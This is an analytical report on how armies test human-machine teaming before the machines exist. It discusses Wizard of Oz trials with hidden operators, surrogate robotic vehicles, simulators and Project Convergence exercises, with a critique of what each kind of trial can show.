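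The operator follows rules taken from the specification. Exercise staff drive vehicles past in a fixed order, so a script can supply the machine's report on each one, including the wrong reports, and the operator doesn't choose when to make a mistake. The operator is needed only to answer the leader's questions, which nobody can script completely. The operator sees only the vehicle's camera picture and answers from a list of permitted replies. If the leader asks whether a friendly patrol is due back along the road, the operator must reply that the system doesn't know, even if the operator knows the answer.

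The experimenters then add delays. In the first of three experiments in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016), teams flew a simulated uncrewed aircraft, and typed messages were read an average of 10.5 seconds after they were sent. Software can hide the operator's hesitation by holding every reply until the 12 seconds are up, but it can't make the operator faster. To match the speed of the software in the US Air Force's DASH 3 experiment, a hidden planner would have had to prepare the plans in advance.

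The experimenters conceal the operator by using a separate room and entrance and by keeping the operator away from participants during breaks. They also need a cover story that explains any odd behaviour by the machine. A few practice sessions will show which questions the permitted replies do not cover.

In the trial, 20 leaders each receive 50 reports, five of them wrong, for a total of 100 planted errors. If the leaders stop 65 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 74 percent, and the assumption fails. If they stop 78, the interval runs from about 70 to 86 percent, and the trial is too small to settle the question. The true intervals are probably somewhat wider, because one inattentive leader may miss all five errors. The experimenters should also check the log against the script, because an operator who corrected some of the planted errors would have simulated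 a more accurate machine than the one specified.

Finally, they debrief the leaders. They ask what the leaders thought they were working with, and only then reveal the operator and the planted errors.

### When the operator understands more than the machine will

The US Army Research Laboratory wants soldiers to be able to give robots orders in ordinary speech, as they do with one another. *Applying the Wizard-of-Oz Technique to Multimodal Human-Robot Dialogue* (Marge, Bonial and colleagues, 2017) describes how the laboratory used hidden operators to find out what people would say. A participant directed a small robot through a building from another location. The participant had a map and could ask for photographs, but no live video was available.

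Two operators played the robot. One handled the conversation, turning the participant's words into a limited set of movement orders and asking questions when an instruction was unclear, while the other drove the robot. This meant neither operator had to do both jobs at once. It also matched a planned division in the software, so engineers could later replace each operator separately. The conversation operator followed written guidelines on when to ask for clarification, and the researchers refined these guidelines in practice sessions.

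Marge and colleagues found the division of labour workable, but they do not report the number of participants or any measure of how well the task went. Their paper shows that the set-up can run, but not that soldiers and robots can work together this way. The imaginary robot could also catch instructions that were clear as English but impossible in that room, because the conversation operator could see the map, the photographs and the driver's video. Software that understood such an instruction but could not compare it with the scene would pass it on.

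Researchers from the Finnish National Defence University and Tampere University used hidden operators in a much larger simulation. *Defining Autonomous Functionalities of Narrow Artificial Intelligences* (Andersson, Laine and Okkonen, 2025) reports 48 virtual battles in which a platoon defended against a mechanised infantry company. In all but four, the platoon had 16 Laykka ground vehicles, expendable robots that could fire a machine gun or explode beside a target. Five officers drove the robots. In the first and third battles of each session, they did so openly, and the platoon could type or shout to them. In the second and fourth, they sat apart and posed as an AI that the platoon could reach only through a message screen.

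The questionnaire results come from 458 people, nearly all of them conscripts. Depending on the question, 26 to 54 percent responded positively to the autonomous vehicles, 5 to 17 percent negatively and the rest neutrally. Conscripts said that having a machine ahead of them made them feel safer. But only 92 people had commanded the vehicles directly. The others, about 80 percent of the sample, were judging machines that other people had used. Andersson and colleagues pooled the two groups' answers because their views did not differ significantly.

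The study was a quasi-experiment, so it did not assign people to conditions at random. Groups swapped sides after two battles, so each group defended first with openly human drivers and then with the supposed AI. By the second battle, the defenders had more practice, could no longer shout, and had been given a different idea of what was driving the vehicles. Any of these changes could explain a difference between the two battles. The same officers had driven openly in the previous battle, so some conscripts may have guessed that the officers were still driving, and the paper reports no check of what the conscripts believed. The study is also weak evidence of how much the robots helped, because only four battles were fought without vehicles.

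The study's most useful finding is that the conscripts' orders to the "AI" were often so ambiguous that the officers playing it misunderstood them. This finding does not depend on comparing the conditions. Officers know the tactics, the vehicles and the language, so software is unlikely to do better with the same words. More generally, if a person who understands more than the planned machine fails in its role, that is strong evidence against the assumption being tested, but a success is only weak evidence for it because the person may have relied on understanding that the machine will lack.

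This reasoning reverses for abilities in which machines may surpass people. The five officers had about three vehicles each, struggled to switch between them, and sometimes sent one that was far out of position. Software running on every vehicle might not have that problem, so the officers' difficulty is weak evidence of how well an AI would coordinate a group.

The simulation also showed that vehicles blowing themselves up near friendly trenches could kill the soldiers they were protecting, a hazard the designers could address before building anything. Andersson and colleagues propose zones in which the AI may not fire or blow up a vehicle unless a human overrides the restriction.

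To prevent misunderstandings, they recommend that soldiers give orders in a fixed format, like the one for requesting artillery fire. The order would name the vehicle, location, action, target and weapon, and state whether the AI may engage. The observers saw no need for voice commands, because background noise and poor phrasing could cause mistakes in combat. The Army Research Laboratory was pursuing the opposite approach, but for exploring a building rather than fighting off an attack. Neither study compared free and fixed orders. A fixed format also has a drawback for commanders who want machines to act on their intent. The Finnish proposal has no field for the purpose of the attack, so commanders would have to put it under "remarks".

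### Does it matter what participants believe?

A hidden operator imitates a machine's behaviour, while the cover story leads participants to believe they are working with a machine. Cooke and colleagues separated the two in their second experiment by changing only the belief. Each team flew a simulated uncrewed aircraft to photograph targets, with a navigator planning the route, a pilot flying the aircraft and a photographer working the camera. They had to exchange information by text in time for each target. All the pilots were untrained human participants, but the navigator and photographer were told that the pilot was synthetic in half of the 20 teams, and that the pilot was a person at another site in the other half.

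The label made almost no difference to the teams' average scores, which were 259 with a supposed human and 256 with a supposed machine. But people who had been told the pilot was synthetic rated it more highly as a teammate, were more eager to work with it again, and reported a lower workload by the last mission. They also sent more suggestions, 696 against 511, which Cooke and colleagues interpret as a wish to control the automation. That difference did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

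*Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013), an earlier account of the same experiment, reported preliminary observations that teammates ignored the supposed machine and wrote to it tersely. But in the final data, the teams with a supposed machine sent slightly more messages than the others, and the difference was not significant. Armies that change a design after watching the first few sessions of a trial could be misled in the same way.

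The deception may also have failed. When asked at the end, 90 percent of the navigators and photographers in the "synthetic" teams said they had at some point suspected that the pilot was human. Cooke and colleagues think the question prompted some of those answers, but they cannot tell how many. If most participants did not believe the story, the similar scores do not show that believing it has no effect on performance.

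A study with US Army Research Laboratory funding got nearly the opposite result with a different question. Schecter, Hohenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Vero*, had 168 people in 69 teams brainstorm and rank survival equipment over video calls with an animated "AI teammate", voiced by one of 23 hidden operators. Afterwards, participants chose whether the teammate was most likely a technology, a human or something else. About 92 percent chose technology. The two studies' percentages cannot be compared, because "most likely" allows for some doubt, whereas "at any time" counts even a passing suspicion. Researchers should ask trial participants an open question first and then ask how confident they are.

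Schecter and colleagues also gave participants a detailed cover story. In an introductory video, they showed a commercial assistant making a phone call in a convincing human voice, explained that the teammate had several accents, and claimed that nobody had heard of the teammate because it was classified. People who now use language models every day may need less persuading that a teammate is an AI, though soldiers who know their equipment well may need more.

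Hiding the human is easier when the supposed machine never speaks. In *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?*, Musick and colleagues studied three groups of all-human teams, 46 teams in total, and led two of the groups to believe that one or more teammates were autonomous. According to *A Critique of Human-Autonomous Team Dynamics* (Shi, 2023), teams of three had to escape from an island in a computer game that did not let them talk or type to one another. Fifteen teams knew that everyone was human, 15 thought they had one AI member, and in the other 16, one person thought both teammates were AI. Only four participants doubted the story.

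The researchers interviewed the teams afterwards. Shi reports that members of the openly human teams described reading one another's movements and timing, and helping without being asked. People who thought both teammates were machines concentrated on their own tasks and reacted to events instead of planning together. This suggests that people may stop cooperating before a machine has done anything to discourage them, which matters for the assumption that soldiers will cooperate with machines. But the evidence is what students said about a game, and interviews cannot show how much the belief changed what they did.

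If believing that they are working with a machine mainly affects soldiers' opinions, researchers could tell soldiers in a trial of team performance that a person is playing the machine, but they would need the deception in a trial of trust. There is too little published evidence to rely on that distinction. An army could test it by running a few sessions of the same trial openly and comparing the scores with those from the other sessions.

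### A working AI compared with a trained human

Most Wizard of Oz studies end before the real machine exists, so nobody learns how good the imitation was. Cooke and colleagues' third experiment is unusual because the Air Force Research Laboratory had built a working AI pilot. The software modelled human thought processes, flew the simulated aircraft and exchanged text messages with its teammates. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) later reported the comparison in a journal.

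Thirty teams flew five missions of up to 40 minutes each. Ten teams had the synthetic pilot, ten had an untrained human pilot, and ten had as their pilot an experimenter who knew the task and followed a script for asking for information at the right moment. The other two members of each team were untrained people. Each score below is out of 1,000.

| | Synthetic pilot | Untrained human | Trained experimenter |
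|---|---|---|---|
| Team's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |

The teams with the synthetic pilot did about as well on the mission as those with an untrained human, and the gap in mission scores, between 293 and 249, was not statistically significant. But the synthetic pilot flew worse than the untrained humans, and its teams took longer to get a good photograph at each target. The teams with a trained experimenter did best on every measure. Only their mission scores improved with practice, while those of the teams with the synthetic pilot fell.

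The synthetic pilot's main weakness was coordination. Its teams did not develop the habit of sending information before anyone asked for it. They averaged 14.9 unprompted updates, compared with 25.5 in the experimenter's teams, and repeated more of their requests. When the researchers introduced surprises, such as a new target, the experimenter's teams had about seven times higher odds of dealing with one successfully. A separate analysis, *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, found that teams with the synthetic pilot reorganised their communication and flying less when conditions changed.

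Cooke and colleagues used the experimenter to show how well a team could do with an expert pilot, not to predict how the AI would perform. Still, the comparison shows the danger of having an expert stand in for the machine. A planner who had used the scores of the experimenter's teams as a forecast would have overestimated the mission score by 105 points, more than a third. The experimenter's advantage came partly from anticipating what teammates needed. An operator may do this without noticing, and it may be missing from a specification.

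Testing the AI without people would also have been misleading. Over 120 trial runs with simple software in the other two roles, the synthetic pilot averaged 889, well above the human average, but with human teammates it scored 608. The researchers had even given those teammates message templates, because the synthetic pilot could not understand every message people might send. An army would need the same templates in the field, or a more capable AI.

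The mission score of 293 also does not reflect what happened in four of the 50 missions with the synthetic pilot, when it stopped interacting with its teammates even though they wrote to it correctly and on time. The researchers treated those scores as missing and replaced them with statistical estimates. That is a reasonable way to study coordination, but a crew in the field would have to cope with an aircraft that stopped answering on 8 percent of missions. Designers of a Wizard of Oz trial should have the operator stop responding occasionally, because a human playing a machine rarely does so unprompted.

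In a later experiment, the same research group had a hidden experimenter imitate the way this AI communicated. The group could copy the AI's faults because it had watched the AI work. A programme with no working machine has to guess at the faults, so it should run its trial at several levels of machine ability. In the road-watching example, the hidden operator might make errors at rates of 5, 10 and 20 percent, with and without unprompted warnings. If leaders stop enough errors only in the most favourable version, the army has learned how well the machine must perform to be worth buying.

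### Hiding the AI instead of the human

In October 2025, British and American researchers reversed the method by presenting an AI's decisions as a medic's. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a statement from Britain's defence research laboratory, describes trials at Colchester and Brize Norton. The trials used methods from In the Moment, a DARPA programme to test whether people delegate more readily to an AI that shares their priorities.

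The researchers first recorded how each medic made difficult choices, on a desktop computer and then in virtual reality. The scenarios involved mass casualties and had no agreed right answer. A medic might have to choose between an injured attacker and a victim, or between a comrade and a stranger with comparable injuries. An AI then played a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or did not. Participants reviewed the lead medic's decisions and said whether they would trust it enough to delegate to it. They learned only after the exercise that it was an AI.

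Dstl gives no results. It does not say how many medics took part or how often they delegated, only that the analysis will inform further research.

Hiding the AI lets researchers study the effect of shared priorities without medics' opinions of AI influencing the results. In service, however, medics would know they were working with an AI, and that might matter more to them than shared priorities. The researchers could measure this effect by showing a second group the same decisions, labelled as an AI's. Willingness to delegate also differs from calibrated trust. A medic who favours comrades may willingly delegate to a system that also favours them, even if its decisions are poor.

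### Keeping operators consistent and participants informed

Schlögl and colleagues interviewed 20 researchers and designers who had run Wizard of Oz studies. Nine mentioned delays caused by the operator's workload, seven mentioned difficulty hiding the operator, and seven mentioned difficulty keeping the operator's behaviour consistent. One pointed out that if the operator's behaviour varies, the experimenter cannot tell which version of the system a participant is commenting on.

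Operators also change over time. Observers of the Finnish battles saw the officers learn quickly in the first scenarios and develop new skills during the week, so later platoons probably had a better "AI" than earlier ones. Operators also get tired, and may then miss messages or forget the rules. Experimenters can limit these effects by training operators until their performance levels off, keeping shifts short, and dividing each operator's sessions evenly between the conditions. They can then check whether the results depend on the operator or the hour.

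Restricting what operators can say helps too. In a search-and-rescue experiment, *When robots reshape teams*, the hidden operator of a robot chose from recorded phrases, and a human navigator in the comparison condition gave the same prompts. Schecter and colleagues gave their 23 operators a script and found no significant difference in the average length of what they said. But two operators can give different advice in the same number of words, so comparing their answers to an identical set of test questions would reveal more. A tighter script also means researchers learn less about requests that nobody foresaw, and learning about those is often the reason for using a person. An army might therefore start with a loosely scripted operator to find out what soldiers ask for, then use strict rules once it has an assumption to test.

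Researchers need to justify deceiving participants, and Schlögl and colleagues insist on a proper debriefing afterwards. Soldiers may feel unable to refuse a study that their commander supports, so someone outside their chain of command should ask for their consent. They can agree in advance to take part in a study that withholds some details until the end. A false briefing about a "classified" system could also make them doubt the next briefing, even if it is true. A more dangerous risk is that soldiers who are never told about the operator might trust the real machine as if it had a human's understanding. Debriefings should therefore explain which abilities belonged to the operator and which the army expects the machine to have.

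Operators also need some protection. Schecter and colleagues saw participants treat the supposed AI unkindly several times, and they advise preparing operators to stay composed and in role.

Riek (2012), in *Wizard of Oz studies in HRI*, reviewed the method's use in research on human-robot interaction and proposed guidelines for reporting such studies. Readers of a report on a military trial would need to know what the operator could see and hear, which replies the rules allowed, and how the operator trained. They would also need to know how many planted errors the operator delivered as planned, every departure from the rules, and what participants believed. A full report lets engineers compare the operator's rules with the finished machine and repeat the trial if the machine turns out to be slower, less perceptive or wrong in different ways, but it cannot correct for an operator who understood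 more than the machine can.

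## What have substitute vehicles and simulators shown?

A hidden operator can imitate a machine's decisions, but soldiers directing a real robotic vehicle must also deal with hills that block its radio signal, dust on its cameras and a gun that shakes as the vehicle moves. Armies reproduce these problems with surrogate vehicles, existing ones modified to stand in for future robotic vehicles. They use simulators for designs that would be too expensive to build and battles that would take too many people to stage.

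The US Army used substitute vehicles and simulators to develop its Robotic Combat Vehicle, an armed vehicle with no crew on board that would scout ahead of soldiers. Between 2019 and 2024, the Army gradually replaced them with real equipment, and some problems appeared only in the later trials.

### Battles with vehicles that did not exist

In September 2019, 30 infantry soldiers spent five days commanding Robotic Combat Vehicles in a video-game environment, against a simulated enemy in open country and in towns. The U.S. Army's *3rd virtual experiment informs future manned-unmanned teaming missions* (2019) lists the organisers' questions, including how soldiers would cope with a weak radio signal and how to organise the crews. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who led the Army's work on new combat vehicles, also wanted to know whether a lighter, less protected vehicle could do as well as a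 heavier one with the same weapons.

A simulator suits Coffman's question because programmers can change a vehicle's armour without changing its weapons. But the answer depends on the figures they enter for how easily the enemy can find, hit and destroy each version. One infantryman said the vehicles could mark targets for other vehicles, which then destroyed the targets with missiles. That comment mostly confirms that the simulated vehicles worked as programmed.

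*To help develop robotic combat vehicle* (Fisher, 2020) describes a simulation that a team at Fort Benning ran in July 2020. Over three weeks, the team ran dozens of battles, some with robotic vehicles and some without, and also compared two robots with four. Eight of the soldiers came from the 1st Cavalry Division, and each played their real job, such as company commander. They sat at computers in an imitation headquarters. Headquarters work is easier to imitate than driving a robot, because a headquarters receives much the same messages and pictures whether a vehicle or a computer sends them.

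The computer recorded how many each side killed. The organisers also asked the soldiers, "were you more effective with robots than without, and why?", a leading question that favours a yes. The casualty counts are a better measure, though they depend on how well the programmers let the robots see and shoot. Fisher wrote while the team was still analysing the data and reports no results. Neither account mentions a plan that the Army changed because of these simulations.

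### Converted troop carriers at Fort Carson

The first live trial with soldiers took place at Fort Carson, Colorado, in July and August 2020. It used real terrain, radio links and weapons, but substitute vehicles. Roque, in *US Army soldiers wrap up first robotic combat vehicle experiment*, reports that soldiers in two control vehicles directed four robots, which the Army had made from M113 armoured personnel carriers. The control vehicles were modified Bradley fighting vehicles, which AFCEA, an association for military communications, describes as surrogates for the Army's next generation of crewed vehicles.

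Defense News' *Heavy robotic combat vehicles put to test in the Colorado mountains* (2020) reports that when the Army attacked the radio links with electronic warfare, the links automatically switched to another band. The Army also nearly doubled the distance between controller and robot. Coffman was delighted with a map display that showed soldiers where the robots were. But the software that picked out possible targets worked only while the vehicle was stationary, and the weapons needed better stabilisation on rough ground.

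Defense News attributes the stabilisation problem to the "clunky, old M113s". If that is right, a purpose-built vehicle might not have the problem, but the Army could not be sure until it had mounted the weapon on a different vehicle. The radio results depended less on the M113, because the Army could fit the same radios to other vehicles.

Coffman called the experiment "100 percent successful" because the Army had learned from it, but almost any experiment would meet that standard. More usefully, *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making* (Aliotta, 2022) reports that the robots could extend a unit's reach only after three technologies matured: a dependable control link, stabilised sensors and weapons, and autonomous movement. It also reports that a crew of two could drive, shoot and communicate, but would need help with the mental load on long operations.

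The Army Research Laboratory measured how well the crews could shoot. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports scores for four two-person crews, each of which fired in seven live engagements. By the Army's pass mark of 70 out of 100, two crews passed all seven, one passed six, and the least experienced crew passed three. That crew was slow to identify targets and to fire. Six of the seven engagements were defensive, so the scores are limited evidence of how well the crews would shoot during an attack.

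These results are good for a new machine, but its autonomy may have contributed little to them. Soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand, even after substantial training, and the Army limited the robots' self-driving speed for safety. On a scale from 1 to 7, the operators who drove the robots rated their trustworthiness 1.57 on average, and the gunners rated it 3.50. The gunners also rated the robots' autonomous abilities low, although they never used the self-driving feature. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the drivers may have influenced the gunners.

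Low trust may have been the correct response to unreliable prototypes. To find out whether soldiers' trust was calibrated, the researchers would have needed to record when the automation worked and compare that with when soldiers chose to use it.

### From a platoon to a company

In the summer of 2022 the Army held a larger trial at Fort Hood, Texas, with six control vehicles and 12 robots in four platoons. Aliotta reports that the fleet now included light and medium prototypes of the Robotic Combat Vehicle. Soldiers from the 1st Squadron, 7th Cavalry Regiment, carried out reconnaissance and security missions in heat and dust. They faced soldiers from another cavalry regiment, who could change their tactics in response to the robots.

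The control vehicles were still stand-ins, and the driving software was temporary. Engineers had improved the software during the trial and were waiting for the vehicles to come back so they could install the new version. Any result that depended on how well the robots drove themselves was therefore out of date by the time the trial ended.

The Army said it wanted to expose the prototypes' weaknesses before fielding a final version, which it hoped to do as early as 2028. Major Cory Wallace, who led the work on requirements, said soldiers' feedback had defined every requirement for the vehicle so far. Aliotta gives no scores from the trial, but quotes a technician who had heard soldiers say they were starting to feel comfortable with the robots and that a robot might let them send fewer people on a mission.

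### Three control vehicles for four robots

The next trials suggested that operating the robots would take more people. After tests at Fort Irwin, California, in early 2024, Army leaders expected to need one control vehicle for every two robots. Each control vehicle would carry five soldiers: a driver and two pairs, with each pair operating one robot remotely. In July, the squadron that had taken part at Fort Hood tried this ratio with two control vehicles and four robots.

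Lacdan (2024), in *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units*, reports that the platoon needed a third control vehicle to operate effectively and used three for its four robots in an exercise that September. The introduction to Breaking Defense's *More soldiers, control vehicles may be required* says the unit wanted three control vehicles for every two robots, but the body of the article, like Lacdan's, describes three vehicles for four robots.

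| Trial | Control vehicles | Robots | Robots per control vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Carson, 2020 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Fort Hood, 2022 | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| July 2024 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| September 2024 | 3 | 4 | 1.3 |

If each control vehicle holds five soldiers, adding the third vehicle raised the crew from 10 to 15, or from 2.5 to 3.75 soldiers per robot. At that rate, a force with 12 robots, like the one at Fort Hood, would need nine control vehicles and 45 soldiers, rather than the six vehicles and 30 soldiers it would have needed under the earlier plan.

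Brigadier General Chad Chalfont, then head of the Army's armour school, said the platoon also needed the third vehicle to work across different radio networks. Its soldiers had to talk to one another while reporting to their company commander. The fan-out formula leaves out this work because it counts only the time operators spend on the robots.

Lacdan gives no scores for the platoon with two control vehicles or with three, so the new ratio rests on the unit's judgement. The Army could have checked the ratio by having the same crews repeat the July missions with the extra vehicle. The ratio also applies only to robots that need a remote driver. Colonel Scott Shaw, who led the work of developing requirements for ground forces, said the Army still wanted one soldier to control many robots.

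DARPA has since demonstrated something closer to that, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. One operator received a tip about an enemy and sent four ground vehicles to the area. One vehicle scouted ahead while the others waited, and the group then found a target and fired a simulated rocket at it. The vehicles drove and detected targets by themselves, but a human had to approve each shot. DARPA planned to involve serving soldiers in later tests, which will show whether one person can still manage four vehicles while also talking on several radio networks and avoiding enemy fire.

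The Robotic Combat Vehicle itself did not reach service. The Army planned three versions but had cut these to one light version by October 2024. It halted the programme in 2025, partly because its leaders thought the vehicle too expensive to lose to cheap drones. Trials to find out how many soldiers it takes to run a robot could not have resolved that objection. But the Army has continued to use substitutes. According to Polygon Journal's *U.S. Army Aims to Turn Squad Vehicles into Drones*, it planned to fit commercial self-driving technology to its existing infantry vehicles for trials in 2026.

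### Thirteen soldiers in a simulated air and ground force

The Army has also continued to study robotic combat vehicles in simulation. In an Army Research Laboratory study published on 30 September 2026, 13 soldiers spent two weeks operating a mixed formation against an enemy controlled by other people. Military Times reports that they had a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft from the Army's planned new generation of helicopters, and a shared supply of "launched effects", which are small drones and similar devices.

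The researchers found that the soldiers adapted quickly and developed effective ways to coordinate. The soldiers' ratings of their own workload stayed stable as the missions became more complex. The researchers concluded that this kind of teaming was feasible under the conditions tested, without an unsustainable mental burden. Military Times cautions that the study simulated one particular formation and did not show that a whole brigade could manoeuvre autonomously.

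Stable ratings are encouraging, but they have two possible explanations. The soldiers may have had capacity to spare, or two weeks of practice may have improved their skills as fast as the missions became harder. The researchers could separate these explanations by giving some soldiers the complex missions first. Self-ratings can also miss some of the workload, as the eye-tracking results of Wright and colleagues suggested. Military Times describes no comparison with a force without robots, so the study is evidence that soldiers can run such a formation, but not that it fights better.

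The simulated force had one control vehicle for every two robots, the ratio that the cavalry platoon had given up two years earlier. Both results can be right if the simulated robots needed less attention or had more reliable radio links than the real ones. Before relying on the simulation, an army should compare how often operators had to step in during it with how often they have to with real vehicles on rough ground.

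### One robot on a range and in a simulator

Wingman, an older Army project, used the same robot software in the field and indoors. The robot was an armed Humvee, and a crew of five in a second Humvee controlled it. The software could detect possible targets in the gun's field of view, follow one the crew selected, and keep the gun aimed at it. The commander authorised each shot, and a human gunner pulled the trigger.

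*US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2019) reports that one crew of soldiers and one of Marines tried Wingman on a range at Fort Benning in October 2018. The crews first trained in a classroom and on a simulator, then practised on the range without ammunition and with blanks. They fired live rounds only in stationary runs. The engineers who built the system demonstrated the full live-fire exercise, and an engineer drove the crews' own vehicle.

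The purpose was to collect the crews' opinions of the training, robot and displays. Two crews can reveal problems such as a confusing button, but they are too few to predict how well a typical crew will shoot, especially because the Army had chosen experienced people. The Marines taught combat skills, and all the soldiers had already qualified in gunnery.

A later Wingman study, *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (2020), tested 28 military cadets in pairs, using only the simulator. One cadet drove the robot and the other operated its weapon. Each pair completed five engagements with targets visible for 100 seconds and five with targets visible for 50 seconds, the standard time for crewed vehicles. Putting 14 novice crews through such a comparison with live ammunition would be slow and costly.

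The simulation was also unrealistic because a retired master gunner who worked with the researchers played the commander. Most of the crew's conversation consisted of his instructions, so the researchers could not use several standard methods for studying team communication. His experience may also have concealed mistakes that two cadets and an ordinary commander would have made. The trained experimenter who acted as pilot in Cooke and colleagues' study had a similar effect.

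The study found that neither performance scores nor questionnaires fully captured trust within a team, and it recommended combining them with speech, behaviour and physical signs such as heart rate. This advice is useful for designing trials, but it does not show how well a simulator predicts results on a range. Testing that would require the same crews to carry out the same engagements in both. Wingman came close because its simulator ran the vehicles' own software, but the virtual range was a copy of one in Michigan and the live trial took place in Georgia.

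### Aircraft that stand in for other aircraft

The US Air Force can reproduce more of a future machine's behaviour with a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 whose computers can make it handle like other aircraft. In 2023 AI software flew it in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, while safety pilots sat in the X-62A ready to take over. The flights showed that software could control a real fighter at close quarters. They could not show whether a pilot fights better with such software as a partner, because the human pilot was the AI's opponent and the safety pilots were there to prevent an accident.

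The same DARPA programme studied pilots' trust using an L-29 jet trainer. A pilot in the back seat wore sensors while a safety pilot in the front seat carried out the AI's commands by hand, making the aircraft appear to fly itself. This method combines a surrogate aircraft with a hidden operator. Unlike a desktop simulator, it exposes the pilot in the back seat to the physical forces of a manoeuvre they did not choose.

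Existing drones can also stand in for uncrewed wingmen. In October 2025, an F-22 fighter pilot used a cockpit tablet to command an MQ-20, an older jet-powered drone. This showed that the link and the controls worked in the air. The flight involved one drone and no enemy, so it could not test the assumption that a pilot can direct two to five wingmen in a fight. The flights announced in February 2026 could not test that assumption either, because they tested the government-owned architecture that connects software to aircraft. In those flights, each of the Air Force's two prototype wingmen used software from a different company.

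A better test would start with a pilot, two surrogate wingmen and an opponent, then add more wingmen while measuring how well the pilot still flies and fights. The added wingmen could be simulated on the pilot's display, as long as they responded with realistic delays.

### What soldiers did at Project Convergence

Project Convergence, the Army's series of large experiments, uses stand-ins in a much bigger exercise. In 2024 the first robotics platoon took part with borrowed or substitute versions of several drones the Army had yet to buy. It faced the resident enemy force at the National Training Center in California.

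Young and Winstead report that the platoon's air section destroyed whole platoons and armoured vehicles before any soldier fired a shot. On the ground, the robots were supposed to meet the enemy first, but soldiers in the leading rifle platoon often opened fire before the robots did. A test of the robots alone would have missed this. The Army's promise not to trade blood for first contact depends on riflemen holding back as well as on robots going forward.

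The ground robots could not operate far from their controllers unless a drone relayed the signal. Young and Winstead recommend giving the platoon an extra aircraft for this job, and that aircraft would presumably need an operator too. As with the third control vehicle, the trial revealed work that the plan had not accounted for.

Defense One's *Army's latest networked-warfare experiment 'took back' Fort Irwin* (2025) reported that the 2025 event had pointed to a need for more robots. In April 2026, a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division tried using large numbers of them at a separate training exercise in Louisiana. Breaking Defense's *How one US Army brigade is learning to sacrifice robots* (2026) describes soldiers standing by while drones and ground robots attacked an enemy position ahead of them.

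The brigade used 35 drones and just over 100 pounds of explosive, according to News Anyway's *US Army's 101st Airborne Tested a Robotic Combined Arms Breach at JRTC* (2026). Some drones struck bunkers and machine guns, others dropped smoke, and two ground robots blew up the remaining mines and wire. Colonel Ryan Bell, the brigade's commander, said the riflemen then met no resistance and the attack cost less than three artillery barrages. The trial used real robots against mock defences. It shows that soldiers could coordinate the sequence, but a real minefield might survive the explosives, and a real enemy might learn to shoot down the drones.

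More than 8,500 soldiers took part in Project Convergence in July 2026. First Lieutenant Nicholas LeClair said in DefenseScoop's *How soldiers wrestled with drones in the Mojave Desert* (2026) that he had only one Bradley and a handful of soldiers left on the first day. They set up a drone in a corner of the valley and destroyed passing vehicles without exposing themselves.

The desert exercises also revealed problems that a simulator would show only if its designers had anticipated them. Fakti.bg's *WSJ: Exercises reveal US problems with combat drones*, a summary of press reports, says that some drones overheated in the sun and lost their video behind hills or under jamming. Wind, terrain and airspace rules kept the drones from reaching their advertised range. One drone kit weighed about 13.6 kilograms, so soldiers left some of the batteries and cases behind. A planner relying on the drones'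 specified range and endurance would have overestimated what those soldiers could do with them.

In the same exercise, simulation added to the live data. The U.S. Army's *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* describes how computers fed the division's new command network data that the Army could not produce live because of cost, availability or the design of the experiment. More than 100 assessors recorded the results. This was a sensible division of labour, since the simulation supplied the volume of traffic that a large war would create while real soldiers dealt with heat, hills and batteries.

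### A planning tool with replaceable AI

Most substitutes go out of date. By the time the Army finished the Fort Hood trial, its engineers had better driving software, and finding out what difference it made would have required another trial. The Army Research Laboratory designed COA-GPT, its experimental planning platform, to make repeat trials easier. Amar Marathe, who manages the programme, told DVIDS, the US military's media service, that researchers can replace individual components and test new AI without rebuilding the whole system.

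To test whether a newer language model helps a planning staff, the laboratory could change only the model, keep the map, displays and planning problems the same, and compare the plans. If it also changed the displays, it could not tell which change had made the difference. It would also need to use different staffs for each model, or have half the staffs start with each one, so that practice did not skew the comparison. It should watch for officers who carry their trust in the old model over to a new one that makes different mistakes.

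The laboratory's announcement of the July 2026 trial at Project Convergence does not include scores for the plans or the time staffs took to make them, so planning in seconds remains a goal. The laboratory intends to study how generative AI changes a planning staff's responsibilities and which skills planners will need.

Bell thinks the staff will remain essential. His brigade used AI to process 25,000 battlefield reports in the April exercise, and he said it gave commanders a clearer picture. But he told reporters that language models are not good at developing courses of action because they "don't really understand three-dimensional space". That is one commander's view of the models his brigade had used. In the Air Force's DASH 3 experiment, nearly all of the best software's plans were viable, although people had prepared its data and the problems were different from the brigade's.

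COA-GPT could help settle the disagreement. Researchers could set planning problems that depend on terrain, such as a ridge that hides an approach or blocks a radio link, and give the same problems to each new model and to experienced staffs. Officers would then score the plans without knowing whether a model or a staff had written them. If the models scored lower than the staffs only on the problems with difficult terrain, Bell would be right about both the result and the reason for it.

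## How far do results from a stand-in carry over to combat?

Suppose section leaders in the road-watching trial stop 90 percent of the wrong reports from a robotic vehicle played by a hidden operator. Planners who want to rely on that figure in war have to allow for four differences between the trial and combat. The leaders worked with a stand-in instead of the real machine, and they may have watched a virtual road instead of a physical one. Nobody was trying to kill them. The hostile vehicles drove past on a schedule, whereas a real enemy would study the machine and try to defeat it.

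Researchers use "transfer" to mean how far a result holds across such gaps. A result can hold across one gap but not another. Using real vehicles on a training area, for example, closes the gap between virtual and physical, but the soldiers still don't face the danger of combat.

### From the stand-in to the real machine

Findings about soldiers, terrain and radio links are most likely to hold for the real machine. The Finnish conscripts' ambiguous orders would confuse software as well as officers. The US cavalry platoon needed its third control vehicle partly to work across several radio networks, and better robots would not remove that need. Team scores are less likely to hold, because a hidden operator may understand more than the machine will. Soldiers may also catch errors at a different rate, because that depends on what the errors look like.

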